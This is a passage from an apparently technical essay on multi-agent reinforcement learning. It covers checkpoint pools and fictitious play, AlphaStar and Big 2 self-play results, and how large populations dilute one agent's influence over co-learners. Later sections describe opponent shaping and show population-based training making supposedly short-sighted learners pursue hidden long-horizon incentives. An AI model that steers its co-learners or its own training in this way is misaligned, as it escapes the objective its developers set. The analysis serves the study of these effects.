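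We can work out how quickly the average improves in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, the agent starts with rock, and it keeps its current move when two replies are equally good. It then produces three versions that play paper, six that play scissors, nine that play rock, and so on. The agent still cycles, but each run is longer than the last and the average moves towards an even mix:

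| Versions so far | Exploitability of the latest version | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

The guarantee applies to the average, so a developer who deploys only the latest version doesn't benefit from it. The average also improves slowly, since making it ten times less exploitable takes about a hundred times as many versions. The theorem assumes that each new version is a full best response, while a typical checkpoint pool saves a copy after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the agent has finished learning to beat the pool.

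Fictitious play is slow in larger games too. Rudolph and colleagues ran it for 512 rounds with exact best responses and no neural networks. Their test games included hex and noughts and crosses on three-by-three boards, with each player's pieces hidden from the other. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. The comparison methods were variants of counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces regret separately at each decision point:

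| Game | Exploitability, fictitious play | Lowest exploitability among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

Dark hex is the exception because the first player has a fixed plan that always wins. Once fictitious play finds that plan, it doesn't need to balance several strategies.

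### Strength and forgetting in StarCraft

The clearest evidence that training against past opponents reduces forgetting comes from AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of its training, with one map, one race, no exploiters and a limit of ten billion steps. They gave each agent an Elo rating based on 11,000 full games against a separate set of test agents. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the training run.

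| Training opponents | Strength (Elo) | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with more games against the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half past with more games against the hardest | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent that trained only against its current version was almost as strong as the best agent. But at an average point in training, it lost more than half its games to at least one earlier version of itself. Playing half the games against past versions that were hard to beat, instead of the current one, raised the lowest win rate against past versions to 71 per cent without reducing strength.

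Training on past versions alone prevented forgetting about as well as the mixture did, but it produced far weaker agents. Vinyals and colleagues point out that sampling all past players wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats almost every time. Giving more games to the hardest opponents made up only about a third of the difference between uniform sampling and self-play.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much playing strength an agent loses when a pool is used as a barrier. In the best mixture, the agent still plays half its games against a live opponent, which can therefore still influence it quickly. Removing those games would have lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,273, with almost no change in its resistance to its own past versions. The loss might be different in a longer run or in a game where progress depends less on a closely matched opponent.

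### Big 2

A recent study of the card game Big 2 also found live self-play stronger. Each of the four players starts with 13 hidden cards, and the first to get rid of them all wins. Players either beat the combination on the table with a higher one or pass. The winner gains a point for each card left in the other players' hands, and each loser loses a point for each card left in their own.

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and Monte Carlo Q, the second of which estimates each action's value from the final scores of completed games. Each agent trained for 320,000 games, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. In current self-play, the latest policy controlled all four seats. In checkpoint self-play, the current policy or one of up to 20 saved checkpoints controlled the other seats. In the fixed-opponent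 condition, the agent played only against a rule-based program called Smart.

For testing, each agent played 1,000 games against three copies of one of three programs. Random picks any legal move. Greedy plays the weakest combination it legally can. Smart tries to keep useful combinations together and avoids spending its highest cards early. With four players, an agent no better than its opponents would win 25 per cent of games and score about zero. The table gives each agent's win rate, with its average score in brackets:

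| Algorithm and training opponents | Against Smart | Against Greedy | Against Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current policy | 43.5% (2.00) | 64.8% (5.40) | 90.1% (13.10) |
| PPO, checkpoints | 40.6% (1.44) | 61.6% (4.78) | 88.7% (11.74) |
| PPO, Smart only | 37.8% (1.42) | 55.4% (4.55) | 83.9% (11.58) |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 32.5% (0.76) | 50.2% (3.65) | 80.5% (10.92) |
| Monte Carlo Q, checkpoints | 28.8% (0.12) | 44.1% (3.18) | 75.4% (10.35) |
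| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 29.9% (0.36) | 46.7% (3.46) | 77.9% (10.51) |

Current self-play beat checkpoint self-play in all six pairings. Agents trained with it even did better against Smart than agents trained against Smart. Patwa suggests that because Smart always makes the same choice in the same position, its games keep reaching the same few kinds of situation, and the agent learns little about the rest. The current policy gets stronger as the agent does, and playing against it exposes mistakes the agent still makes. Playing against older checkpoints uses part of a small training budget on mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit. Patwa adds that the checkpoints' variety might make an agent more robust in a longer run.

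The size of the advantage is uncertain. With 1,000 test games per result, luck in the deals alone gives PPO's 1.4-point lead against Random a standard error of about 1.4 points. Its leads of 3.2 and 2.9 points against the other two programs have standard errors of about 2.2. Monte Carlo Q's leads are clearer, ranging from 1.8 to 2.8 standard errors. But each figure comes from a single training run, and an algorithm's three results all come from the same pair of trained agents, so they are not independent. Patwa also advises caution about small differences.

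More training data could also explain the advantage. Under current self-play, Patwa's program learned from the decisions made in all four seats. In the other conditions, it learned only from the seats the learner controlled, which was one seat when the opponents were Smart. The same number of games could therefore provide up to four times as many training examples under current self-play. A fairer test would give each condition the same number of decisions to learn from.

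Big 2 also shows how limited the convergence theorem is in practice. The scores add up to zero, but the game has four players, so the theorem would not apply even if the agent learned perfect best responses to a complete average.

### Low exploitability without a pool

Patwa measured results against three simple programs, which cannot show how an agent would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Rudolph and colleagues measured this for neural fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles and other specialised methods, and compared them with three general policy-gradient methods trained by ordinary self-play: PPO, the related PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. They used the four hidden-board games and a version of liar's dice in which each player rolls two five-sided dice.

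For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds. This made 7,000 runs of ten million steps each. The policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall. Neural fictitious self-play came close in a few cases but was usually worse. Policy-space response oracles did badly in most of the games.

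In phantom noughts and crosses, magnetic mirror descent was much less exploitable than policy-space response oracles. Rudolph and colleagues estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 using a trained opponent, which can miss some weaknesses. Only about a tenth of the 50 settings for policy-space response oracles brought exact exploitability below 0.79, and the median was 0.99.

Ordinary self-play should go round in circles in such games, so these results need an explanation. The update rule of magnetic mirror descent suggests one:

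π_next = the policy π that maximises E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_now)

The first term is the expected value of the chosen action A. KL measures how different two policies are. The second term penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, and the third penalises large changes from the current policy. If ρ chooses evenly among all actions, the second term rewards randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, this pulls the agent back towards an even mix when it starts to favour one move, so the agent has less reason to keep countering its own latest strategy.

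PPO and PPG use an entropy bonus for the same purpose, and Rudolph and colleagues found that its size greatly affected results. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while common software libraries set the coefficient between 0 and 0.01. Earlier comparisons may therefore have made ordinary self-play look worse than it is. Consistent with this, Patwa found that a coefficient of 0.05 raised PPO's win rate against Smart in Big 2 from 37.1 to 43.5 per cent, more than the 2.9-point difference between checkpoint and current self-play.

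This evidence shows that a pool isn't necessary for low exploitability in these games, but not that adding one to PPO would make PPO worse, because the compared methods differ in more than their opponents. The versions of neural fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles that Rudolph and colleagues tested find best responses with a value-based algorithm and train a separate network for each player, while the policy-gradient methods train one network for both. AlphaStar's ablation is a better test of the opponents' effect, since it kept the rest of the training method the same.

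Rudolph and colleagues list other limits. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only the original versions of the two pool-based methods, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving beyond ten million steps. Before they began, they also expected the policy-gradient methods to do well, and they published their full tuning procedure so that others could check for bias.

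### Training a partner

In a cooperative task, the main danger is that an agent learns habits that only its training partner shares. Suppose two cooks must move around a ring-shaped kitchen. They can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose differently. An agent trained by self-play settles on one direction and works perfectly with a copy of itself. Fictitious play's guarantee doesn't help here, because each direction is already an equilibrium and the agent can't know which one a stranger will use.

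Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tackled this with a method they call Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they settle on different habits.
2. Save three versions of each: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained agent.
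3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to work with partners drawn from them.

The new agent cannot influence any partner's training, because the partners finish learning before it starts and are not refreshed afterward. It has to adapt to them instead. But the partners remember what has happened within an episode, so the agent can still affect how they behave during that episode.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of the cooking game Overcooked, where two players earn a shared reward for each soup they deliver. They compared it with self-play, a population of 32 agents that learned together, and an agent trained alongside a model of human players. In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens without knowing how each partner had been trained. They delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than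 with any of the other three. They also preferred it as a partner, though their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The past checkpoints were essential. Strouse and colleagues trained another version with only the 32 finished partners and tested both versions with partners they had not met. The average numbers of soups delivered per game were:

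| Test partner | With past checkpoints | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The version with checkpoints also did much better with people. Having three times as many partners doesn't explain the improvement, because with only four self-play agents, and so 12 frozen partners, Fictitious Co-Play still delivered 8.4 soups with the human model, compared with 4.7 from training with 32 fully trained partners. The checkpoints seem to help because they vary in skill. An unskilled partner may stand still or do nothing useful, and an agent that has trained only with experts doesn't know how to work around it.

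Here, the method that completely isolated the partners from the agent's influence also had the best results. The comparison with the population that learned together comes closest to testing live against frozen partners, but the variety of partners differed too, because agents that learn together for a shared reward tend to adopt the same habits, while separately trained ones don't. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the developer has to train 32 partners for a billion steps each before training the agent that people will use. Strouse and colleagues tested only one game, and they warn that a more complicated one might need an unrealistically large set of partners.

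### Why the results differ

The benefit of training against past opponents depends partly on how often strategies in a game beat one another in a circle. Vinyals and colleagues counted such circles in AlphaStar's league, meaning trios of players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70 per cent of games. They found about 3,000,000 circles that included an exploiter and about 200 made up entirely of main agents. There were more possible trios with exploiters, but that explains only part of the difference. Main agents supplied an estimated 300 or slightly fewer of the league's 900 players, based on how often they saved copies. On that estimate, about one in 40 trios with an exploiter formed a circle, compared with about one in 19,000 trios of main agents.

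Recent main agents consistently beat older ones rather than going in circles, which may be a result of training against past players and exploiters throughout. Their consistent wins therefore don't show that they could have done without the pool. The agent that trained by self-play alone had a lowest win rate of 46 per cent, which suggests that training against past players and exploiters did help prevent circles.

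The pool's contents also matter. Adding main exploiters to the simplified league raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These gains came from opponents trained to find weaknesses that ordinary checkpoints of the same agent may not expose. But each exploiter is another learner, so the larger leagues probably used more computation too. In Overcooked, by contrast, the useful additions were weak partners that a competitive league would soon stop using.

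With a fixed training budget, time spent on one opponent leaves less for others. Rudolph and colleagues increased the training for each new policy in policy-space response oracles from between 125 and 8,000 episodes to between 2,500 and 160,000. The best tenth of settings did worse in all four hidden-board games, probably because the total number of steps stayed the same, so the method could add fewer policies to its pool. Patwa's short runs faced a similar problem, since every game against a weak checkpoint replaced one against a more evenly matched opponent.

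Agents can also rank differently by their average result than by their worst one. Against a pool of 100 opponents, one agent might win 60 per cent of its games against every opponent, while another wins 70 per cent against 99 of them and always loses to the last. The second has the higher average, 69.3 per cent against 60, but anyone who finds the one winning strategy can beat it every time. Training against a uniform pool rewards the second agent, which is why Vinyals and colleagues gave more games to the hardest opponents. To test whether Patwa's checkpoints gave any protection against such a strategy, one could freeze the two PPO agents, train a new opponent against each, and compare how much each opponent wins.

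## Does a large population dilute one agent's influence?

A population mixes an agent's current play with the play of other learners, much as a checkpoint pool mixes it with old play. In a population of a thousand, an agent faces opponents that have learned almost entirely from others, and it may not meet the same opponent again for a long time. Economists have used this idea since the early 1990s to justify models of learning in which no player tries to teach another.

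### Why the models leave teaching out

A player in fictitious play chooses whatever earns the most in the current round. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, admitted that this is an odd way to play against an opponent one will meet again. Their example, in which a patient row player teaches a fictitious player, is almost identical to the Up/Down game.

Fudenberg and Kreps considered two defences of short-sighted play and found neither satisfactory on its own. The first is that players may care little about the future. But players have to meet often to learn anything, so only an extraordinarily impatient player would ignore the next meeting. The second is that players may believe their actions hardly affect what others do later. But a player who thinks everyone else follows a fixed strategy has to explain why the others are so different from herself.

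They therefore imagined a crowd, with five thousand players in each role, and described three ways in which it might play:

- Each round, one randomly chosen group plays and everyone sees what it did. Any one player takes part so rarely that her current payoff matters more than anything she could gain next time.
- Everyone plays every round in random groups, and an announcement gives only the totals, such as the share of row players who chose the top row. One player barely changes the totals.
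- Everyone plays every round in random groups and remembers only their own games. They know nothing about their current opponents' identity or past.

The version with private memories is the closest to a population of separately trained agents. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) restates the argument for anonymous random matching. A player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again for a long time, or even to meet anyone who has played one of her past opponents. If the population is large enough compared with her patience, it is not worth giving up payoff now to influence an opponent.

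Fudenberg and Kreps called this informal argument plausible but left open whether it had a firm formal basis. Block, Fudenberg and Levine (2019) point out in *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory* that the model Fudenberg and Kreps went on to analyse had a single player on each side, where short-sighted play is harder to justify.

The argument depends on several assumptions, some of them unstated:

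- Matching is random, so the agent cannot keep meeting the same opponent.
- Players are anonymous, so a learner cannot develop a special reply to one agent.
- Each learner updates on its own games or on totals for the whole population.
- Other agents do not act in step with the one trying to teach.
- Influence fades as it passes from one learner to the next.
- The agent discounts future rewards enough, given the size of the population.

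Rare play is a weaker defence against influence in machine learning than among people. A person who plays once a year discounts the next game's payoff by a year. Training algorithms usually discount by the agent's own steps, so an agent that plays once in 5,000 rounds discounts its next game as if it came straight after this one. However, the agent still contributes only about one in 5,000 of the plays that others see from its role.

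### One agent's share of the evidence

Suppose N agents meet in random pairs and each learns only from its own games. In the long run, any one agent supplies 1/(N − 1) of every other agent's observations.

In the earlier stag hunt, where Hare earns 3 and Stag earns 4 or 0, a fictitious player switches from Hare to Stag only when Stag makes up at least three quarters of the actions it has seen. If everyone else plays Hare, a single agent playing Stag can supply that share only when N is 2. Moving learners from Stag to Hare is easier because Hare has to make up only a little over a quarter of the actions they see, and a single agent can supply that share when N is at most 4.

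The same calculation works for learners that follow a gradient. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent that copied its opponent's last move gave a naive learner a slope of 3 − 1 = 2 towards cooperation. If no other agent in the population reciprocates, the reciprocating agent plays only 1/(N − 1) of the learner's games, and the slope becomes 3/(N − 1) − 1.

| Population | One agent's share | Can move learners to Stag? | Can move learners to Hare? | Slope towards cooperation |
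|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Yes | Yes | +2.0 |
| 3 | 50% | No | Yes | +0.5 |
| 4 | 33% | No | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | No | No, but exactly at the threshold | −0.25 |
| 11 | 10% | No | No | −0.7 |
| 101 | 1% | No | No | −0.97 |

In both games, a lone agent in a population of only five loses most, but not all, of its power over these learners. In a population of N, each learner responds to the agent 1/(N − 1) as strongly as it would in a pair, and the agent meets that learner in 1/(N − 1) of its later games. There are N − 1 learners, so for small updates the agent's influence on its next opponent is 1/(N − 1) of what it would be in a pair.

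These shares are long-run averages, and the actual share may be quite different for a learner that has played only a few games. For example, if a learner's first game is against the agent, all of the learner's evidence after that game comes from the agent.

### Ellison's reply

Learners can also pass influence on, because a learner that changes its play after one meeting goes on to affect its later opponents. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, added one rational player to a large population whose members learn from their own games by a form of fictitious play. Ellison found that this contagion sometimes gives the rational player a reason to look beyond the current round, even in a population that large.

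Ellison found that in two-player, two-action games, the dynamics favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. In the stag hunt, that action is Hare, which earns 3 against such an opponent, while Stag earns an average of 2.

Contagion is a problem for the large-population argument because links to the agent spread quickly. After one round, one other player has met the agent. After two, the agent and that player have each met someone new. The number of players linked to the agent, directly or indirectly, roughly doubles each round until most of the population is linked. About 64 per cent of a population of 1,000 is linked after ten rounds, and about 65 per cent of a population of a million after twenty. Fudenberg and Levine's remark about the opponents of one's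 opponents therefore holds only for a short time. After that, a large population limits the agent's influence only if that influence weakens at each link.

We can measure an agent's influence the way epidemiologists measure an infection, by counting how many further plays of an action each play directly causes on average. If this average is below one, the influence dies out. If it is above one, the action spreads through a population of any size, and the spread only takes longer in a larger one.

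Suppose every learner in the stag hunt remembers its last three opponents, and all of them start on Stag. Meeting Hare once lowers a learner's belief in Stag to two thirds, below the three quarters it needs to keep playing Stag, so it plays Hare for the next three rounds. Each play of Hare causes about three more. If one agent always plays Hare, about half the population is playing it by round 12 in a population of 1,000, and by round 23 in a population of a million.

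Stag does not spread in this way. A learner that has seen only Hare must meet Stag three times in a row before it switches. If one agent in a population of 1,000 plays Stag, the chance that it meets the same learner in all three rounds of a given three-round stretch is about one in a million.

The agent that starts the spread of Hare ends up earning 3 a round, when it could have earned 4 by playing Stag with everyone else. Its reward gives it no reason to spread Hare on purpose, but a faulty or badly trained agent could cause the same collapse.

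### How patient must a teacher be?

Learners that remember only the last round are a useful middle case, because each play of Stag causes exactly one more. Suppose everyone plays Hare and one agent starts to play Stag every round. Its first opponent plays Stag in the next round and passes Stag on to someone else. After r rounds, the expected share of learners playing Stag is

1 − (1 − 1/(N − 1))^r

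The agent earns nothing at first and approaches 4 a round as Stag spreads. Playing Stag throughout is worth more than playing Hare throughout if the agent discounts each round's reward by less than 1/(3N − 2) relative to the previous round's:

| Population | Largest discount per round at which teaching pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.34% |
| 1,000 | 0.033% |

This is the exact form of the economists' condition for one game and one kind of learner. To gain from teaching, the agent must value reward over a period that grows in proportion to the population. An agent rewarded equally for every episode would gain from teaching even in a population of 1,000, if the run were long enough.

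When learners average over their whole history and there are three or more players, one agent's long-run share of their observations never reaches three quarters, so the agent cannot succeed in teaching them just by continuing for longer.

### Populations near a tipping point

An agent that makes up a small share of the population can still decide the outcome when learners are close to switching. Suppose 102 agents all see the totals after each round. Seventy-five always play Stag, 26 are fictitious players that currently play Hare, and one can play either. If that agent plays Hare, each learner sees 75 of the 101 others play Stag, or 74.3 per cent. If it plays Stag, the figure is 75.2 per cent, just above the threshold for switching.

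Against 101 opponents of whom 75 play Stag, the agent earns 2.97 a round from Stag, only 0.03 less than from Hare. If the learners have already seen 100 rounds, it must play Stag for 300 more to raise their average to three quarters. It loses about 9 over those 300 rounds, compared with the 900 a teacher loses in the two-player version. All 26 learners are then willing to switch to Stag. Once they do, the agent earns 4 a round and recovers its loss in nine rounds.

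A minority can also win over a population by being slow to change its mind. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, simulated a game in which players gain by choosing the same action and neither action is better. Most agents started out expecting action A. When the minority who expected B held that belief much more strongly, the population very probably ended up choosing B. The effect was stronger when agents saw only their own matches than when they all saw the same information.

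None of those agents was trying to teach. Agents with strong beliefs keep playing B while the others adapt to what they see, so more of the population moves to B. An agent with a low learning rate, or one the developer has frozen, could have a similar effect on faster learners. The simulation had a minority of agents with strong beliefs, so it doesn't show that one would be enough.

Block and colleagues found a case in which one agent can be influential in a large population. In one of their models, learners see only the best payoff that anyone in their own role currently receives, not what others do. They try actions at random if they are doing noticeably worse, and they sometimes make mistakes.

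Block and colleagues count how many mistakes it takes to move a population from one equilibrium to another. If everyone in each role plays the same action, the number generally grows in proportion to the population. If the population is balanced between several actions, a single mistake can be enough, however many players there are. That mistake makes some learners discontented, their experiments change others' payoffs, and eventually everyone is searching. We therefore can't infer much about a population's resistance to one agent from its size unless we also know where play has settled.

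### When the population is smaller than it looks

The 1/(N − 1) calculation treats the agents as separate strangers, but training systems often don't work that way.

If one shared network plays all the other seats and updates on the average of its games, a game against the agent has a weight of 1/(N − 1) in the update, but the agent meets the changed network in its next game. With separate learners, the same game changes one opponent in full, and the agent has a 1/(N − 1) chance of meeting that opponent next. For small updates, the expected influence is the same, so pooling data preserves the dilution on average, provided that the algorithm averages the games instead of summing their effects.

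In ordinary self-play, however, the network shared by the other players also controls the agent. A thousand parallel games between copies of that network still involve only one agent. It produces all the training data, and its habits appear in every game.

If k agents behave the same way, they supply k/(N − 1) of each remaining learner's observations. In a population of 1,000, it takes 750 such agents to move the others to Stag and 250 to move them to Hare. Each agent would earn more by playing Hare while the rest taught Stag, so agents with separate parameters and rewards have a reason to leave the teaching to others. Copies that share parameters all change together, so none can drop out on its own. Agents that start from the same pretrained model might also behave alike without shared updates, which would make the effective population smaller than the number of agents.

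**Recognisable agents.** A learner that can tell the agent apart from others can learn a separate reply to it, based only on their games together, as if the two trained alone. A population of N then only delays teaching, because the pair meets in one of every N − 1 rounds. Removing names may not make agents anonymous, since the sequence model that Weis and colleagues trained could identify an opponent from that opponent's play within a single game.

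If two agents keep meeting, the size of the wider population hardly matters. An agent that supplies 80 per cent of a learner's games can move it to Stag whether the system contains ten agents or ten thousand. After 100 rounds of Hare, the move would take about 1,500 rounds, compared with 300 in an isolated pair. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their language-model shaper and its naive opponent as a fixed pair, so their large effects don't show what the same shaper could do as one of a hundred agents.

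One agent's influence can also spread far through a network of regular partners. Suppose 1,000 agents stand in a ring and each plays both neighbours every round. All of them have played Stag for 100 rounds when one switches permanently to Hare. Each of its neighbours then sees Hare in half its games, which is enough to make it switch too, and each agent that switches influences the next in the same way.

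How fast this happens depends heavily on memory, and averaging over a whole history contains the spread far more than the number of agents does. If learners remember three rounds, the tenth neighbour on each side switches after 20 rounds. If they average over their whole history, the first neighbour takes 100 rounds. The second has by then seen 200 rounds of Stag, so it takes another 200. The wait doubles with each further neighbour, so the tenth switches only when its history is about 102,000 rounds long.

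**Public results.** In two of Fudenberg and Kreps's stories, everyone learns what others have done, and the agent is still only a small part of the record. Publishing results becomes a problem when the record picks out particular agents. In another model that Block and colleagues studied, learners see the highest payoff in their role and the action that earned it. Discontented learners then choose among the best-performing actions they remember. One successful agent can put its action in front of everyone, including players it has never met. (Copying the best performers is also a kind of outer selection, which larger populations make stronger.)

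An agent that plays a small share of all games can still play a large share of the games that reach an unusual position. Suppose one agent in a population of 1,000 steers every game into a certain position, while each of the others does so once in 10,000 games. In each round, the agent produces one such game and the other 999 together produce about 0.1, so the agent accounts for about 91 per cent of them. Learners' behaviour in that position will therefore depend mostly on how the agent has behaved there.

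Ordinary play may not correct what co-learners have learned. Fudenberg and Levine explain that in games with several moves, players can keep wrong beliefs about positions they rarely reach, because their experience doesn't contradict those beliefs. Sampling opponents uniformly doesn't solve this, because it balances how often learners meet each agent, not how often they see each situation.

### Many learners in the same game

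So far, a large population has meant many agents playing in pairs. If they all play in the same game, an agent can influence every co-player at once. *Leading the Pack* (2023) takes opponent shaping into this N-player setting. Advantage Alignment, the method for adding shaping to PPO, also works with more than two agents according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. Its modified advantage for agent i is

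A*_i = A_i + βγ · Σ_{j≠i} (P_i · A_j)

Here A_i is agent i's advantage, meaning how much better than expected an action is for that agent, and A_j is the advantage for co-player j. P_i is the discounted sum of agent i's earlier advantages in the episode, β sets the strength of shaping, and γ is the discount factor. Agent i favours actions that also benefit its co-players if the game has gone better than expected for it, and actions that harm them if the game has gone worse.

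The formula adds up a term for each co-player, so the incentive to shape does not automatically shrink as the group grows. The agent's influence depends on the game. If each learner's reward depends on the average action of the others, one agent again contributes 1/(N − 1). But suppose Stag gives a reward of 4 only when everyone in the group chooses it, and 0 otherwise. One agent can then move the whole group from Stag to Hare by playing Hare in just over a quarter of rounds, whether the group has three members or a hundred. It has much less power to move the group from Hare to Stag, because it can make Stag worthwhile for a learner only if all the others are already playing it.

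Experiments with people provide some evidence of teaching in groups. *Overcoming inefficient lock-in in coordination games with sophisticated and myopic players* (Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of minimum-effort games, in which rewards depend on the lowest effort anyone in the group makes. After coordination had failed, players chose to lower the cost of effort for other members. Brandts and colleagues suggest that sophisticated players expect the others to respond to the last round and try to make efficient coordination easier in later ones. In a 2009 study of two-player coordination games, Hyndman and colleagues explained behaviour with a similar mix of adaptive players and farsighted ones who anticipate how the others will learn.

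These findings show that people's behaviour can fit models of teaching, but not how that behaviour changes with the number of possible partners. Fudenberg and Takahashi note that experimenters commonly match people at random and show them only their own results. If the large-population argument is right, people should give up less payoff to teach under those conditions than when they play the same game with a fixed partner.

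A similar test for machine learning would place one shaping agent among N − 1 naive learners with separate parameters, and vary N while keeping the number of games per agent constant. If dilution were the only effect, the shaper's influence on its next opponent would be roughly proportional to 1/(N − 1) when updates are small. A much slower decline would suggest that the learners were passing the influence on to one another.

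## Can selection and matchmaking bring the influence back?

An ordinary update reinforces whatever earned more reward within an episode, but developers often add a slower selection process. They train several agents in parallel, compare their results after many updates, and replace the worst agents with copies of the best. The copies inherit all of the best agents' behaviour, including anything that helped those agents by changing their opponents. This selection can therefore favour influence over a co-learner even if no agent's own training rewards that influence.

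Suppose a developer runs many separate pairs of agents in the Up/Down game, with the same alternating phases as before. In most pairs, A plays Up throughout and earns 200 per phase. In one pair, A drifts to Down at the end of each phase, which earns it 199 in the first phase and 399 in the second. If the developer compares the agents after one phase, the ordinary A wins by a point. After two phases, the drifting A wins by 598 to 400. It also wins on the second phase alone, by 399 to 200. Selection still favors the A that influenced its partner, even though each agent trained against a frozen opponent and learned from one episode at a time.

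### An agent that plays its own past

Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this effect. An agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot see. It learns only how often to cooperate, and its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor is zero, so training is meant to count only the current step's reward. If the learner is short-sighted, as intended, it will defect. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. This setup resembles self-play with a refresh after every game, except that the opponent is the agent's last action rather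 than its last policy.

Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains a group of learners in parallel and repeats three steps after every interval of T updates:

1. Rank the learners by performance, here their reward on the last step of the interval.
2. Replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters and learning rates.
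3. Change all the learning rates slightly at random.

Many of these agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the discount factor were the same as before. Krueger and colleagues tried groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found that larger groups and shorter intervals made cooperation more likely. Shorter intervals mean that selection happens more often. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, which earns a high reward and is then copied. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so it kept all the benefit of its earlier cooperation. When the members of a population play one another instead, a large population dilutes each agent's influence.

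The same thing happened in a prediction task. The learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the first number's variance from the next one. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, while learners in large groups with population-based training often failed.

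### Why a one-step score was enough

One explanation is that selection optimises over a longer horizon than the learners do. To test it, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer process that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if this explanation is right.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, which meant ranking the agents after every step by that step's reward alone. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

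They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one, A1, switches to defection. If we leave out ordinary updates and follow the copying rule for a few more steps than they do, cooperation recovers:

| Step | A1 | A2 | Other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 replaces A2 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 replaces A1 |
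| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces A1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces A2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces A2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | All are equal |

An agent that defects gets a higher reward for one step, but then it has to play against its own defection. A developer therefore can't rule out this effect by scoring agents only on their most recent episode, because that score already includes the results of their earlier actions.

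### Cooperation without selection

Some short-sighted learners failed even without selection. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward each action has brought and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again zero, and the agents chose an action at random on 10 per cent of steps.

In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in most detail, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated. The agents always learned to defect unless they started with one artificial memory of mutual defection and a previous action set to "cooperate". Some agents that started this way were still cooperating when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

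The explanation lies in when the agent collects its evidence. With 10 per cent random choices, an agent with a settled habit sees these average rewards:

| Current habit | Reward from cooperating | Reward from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperates | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defects | −0.95 | −0.45 |

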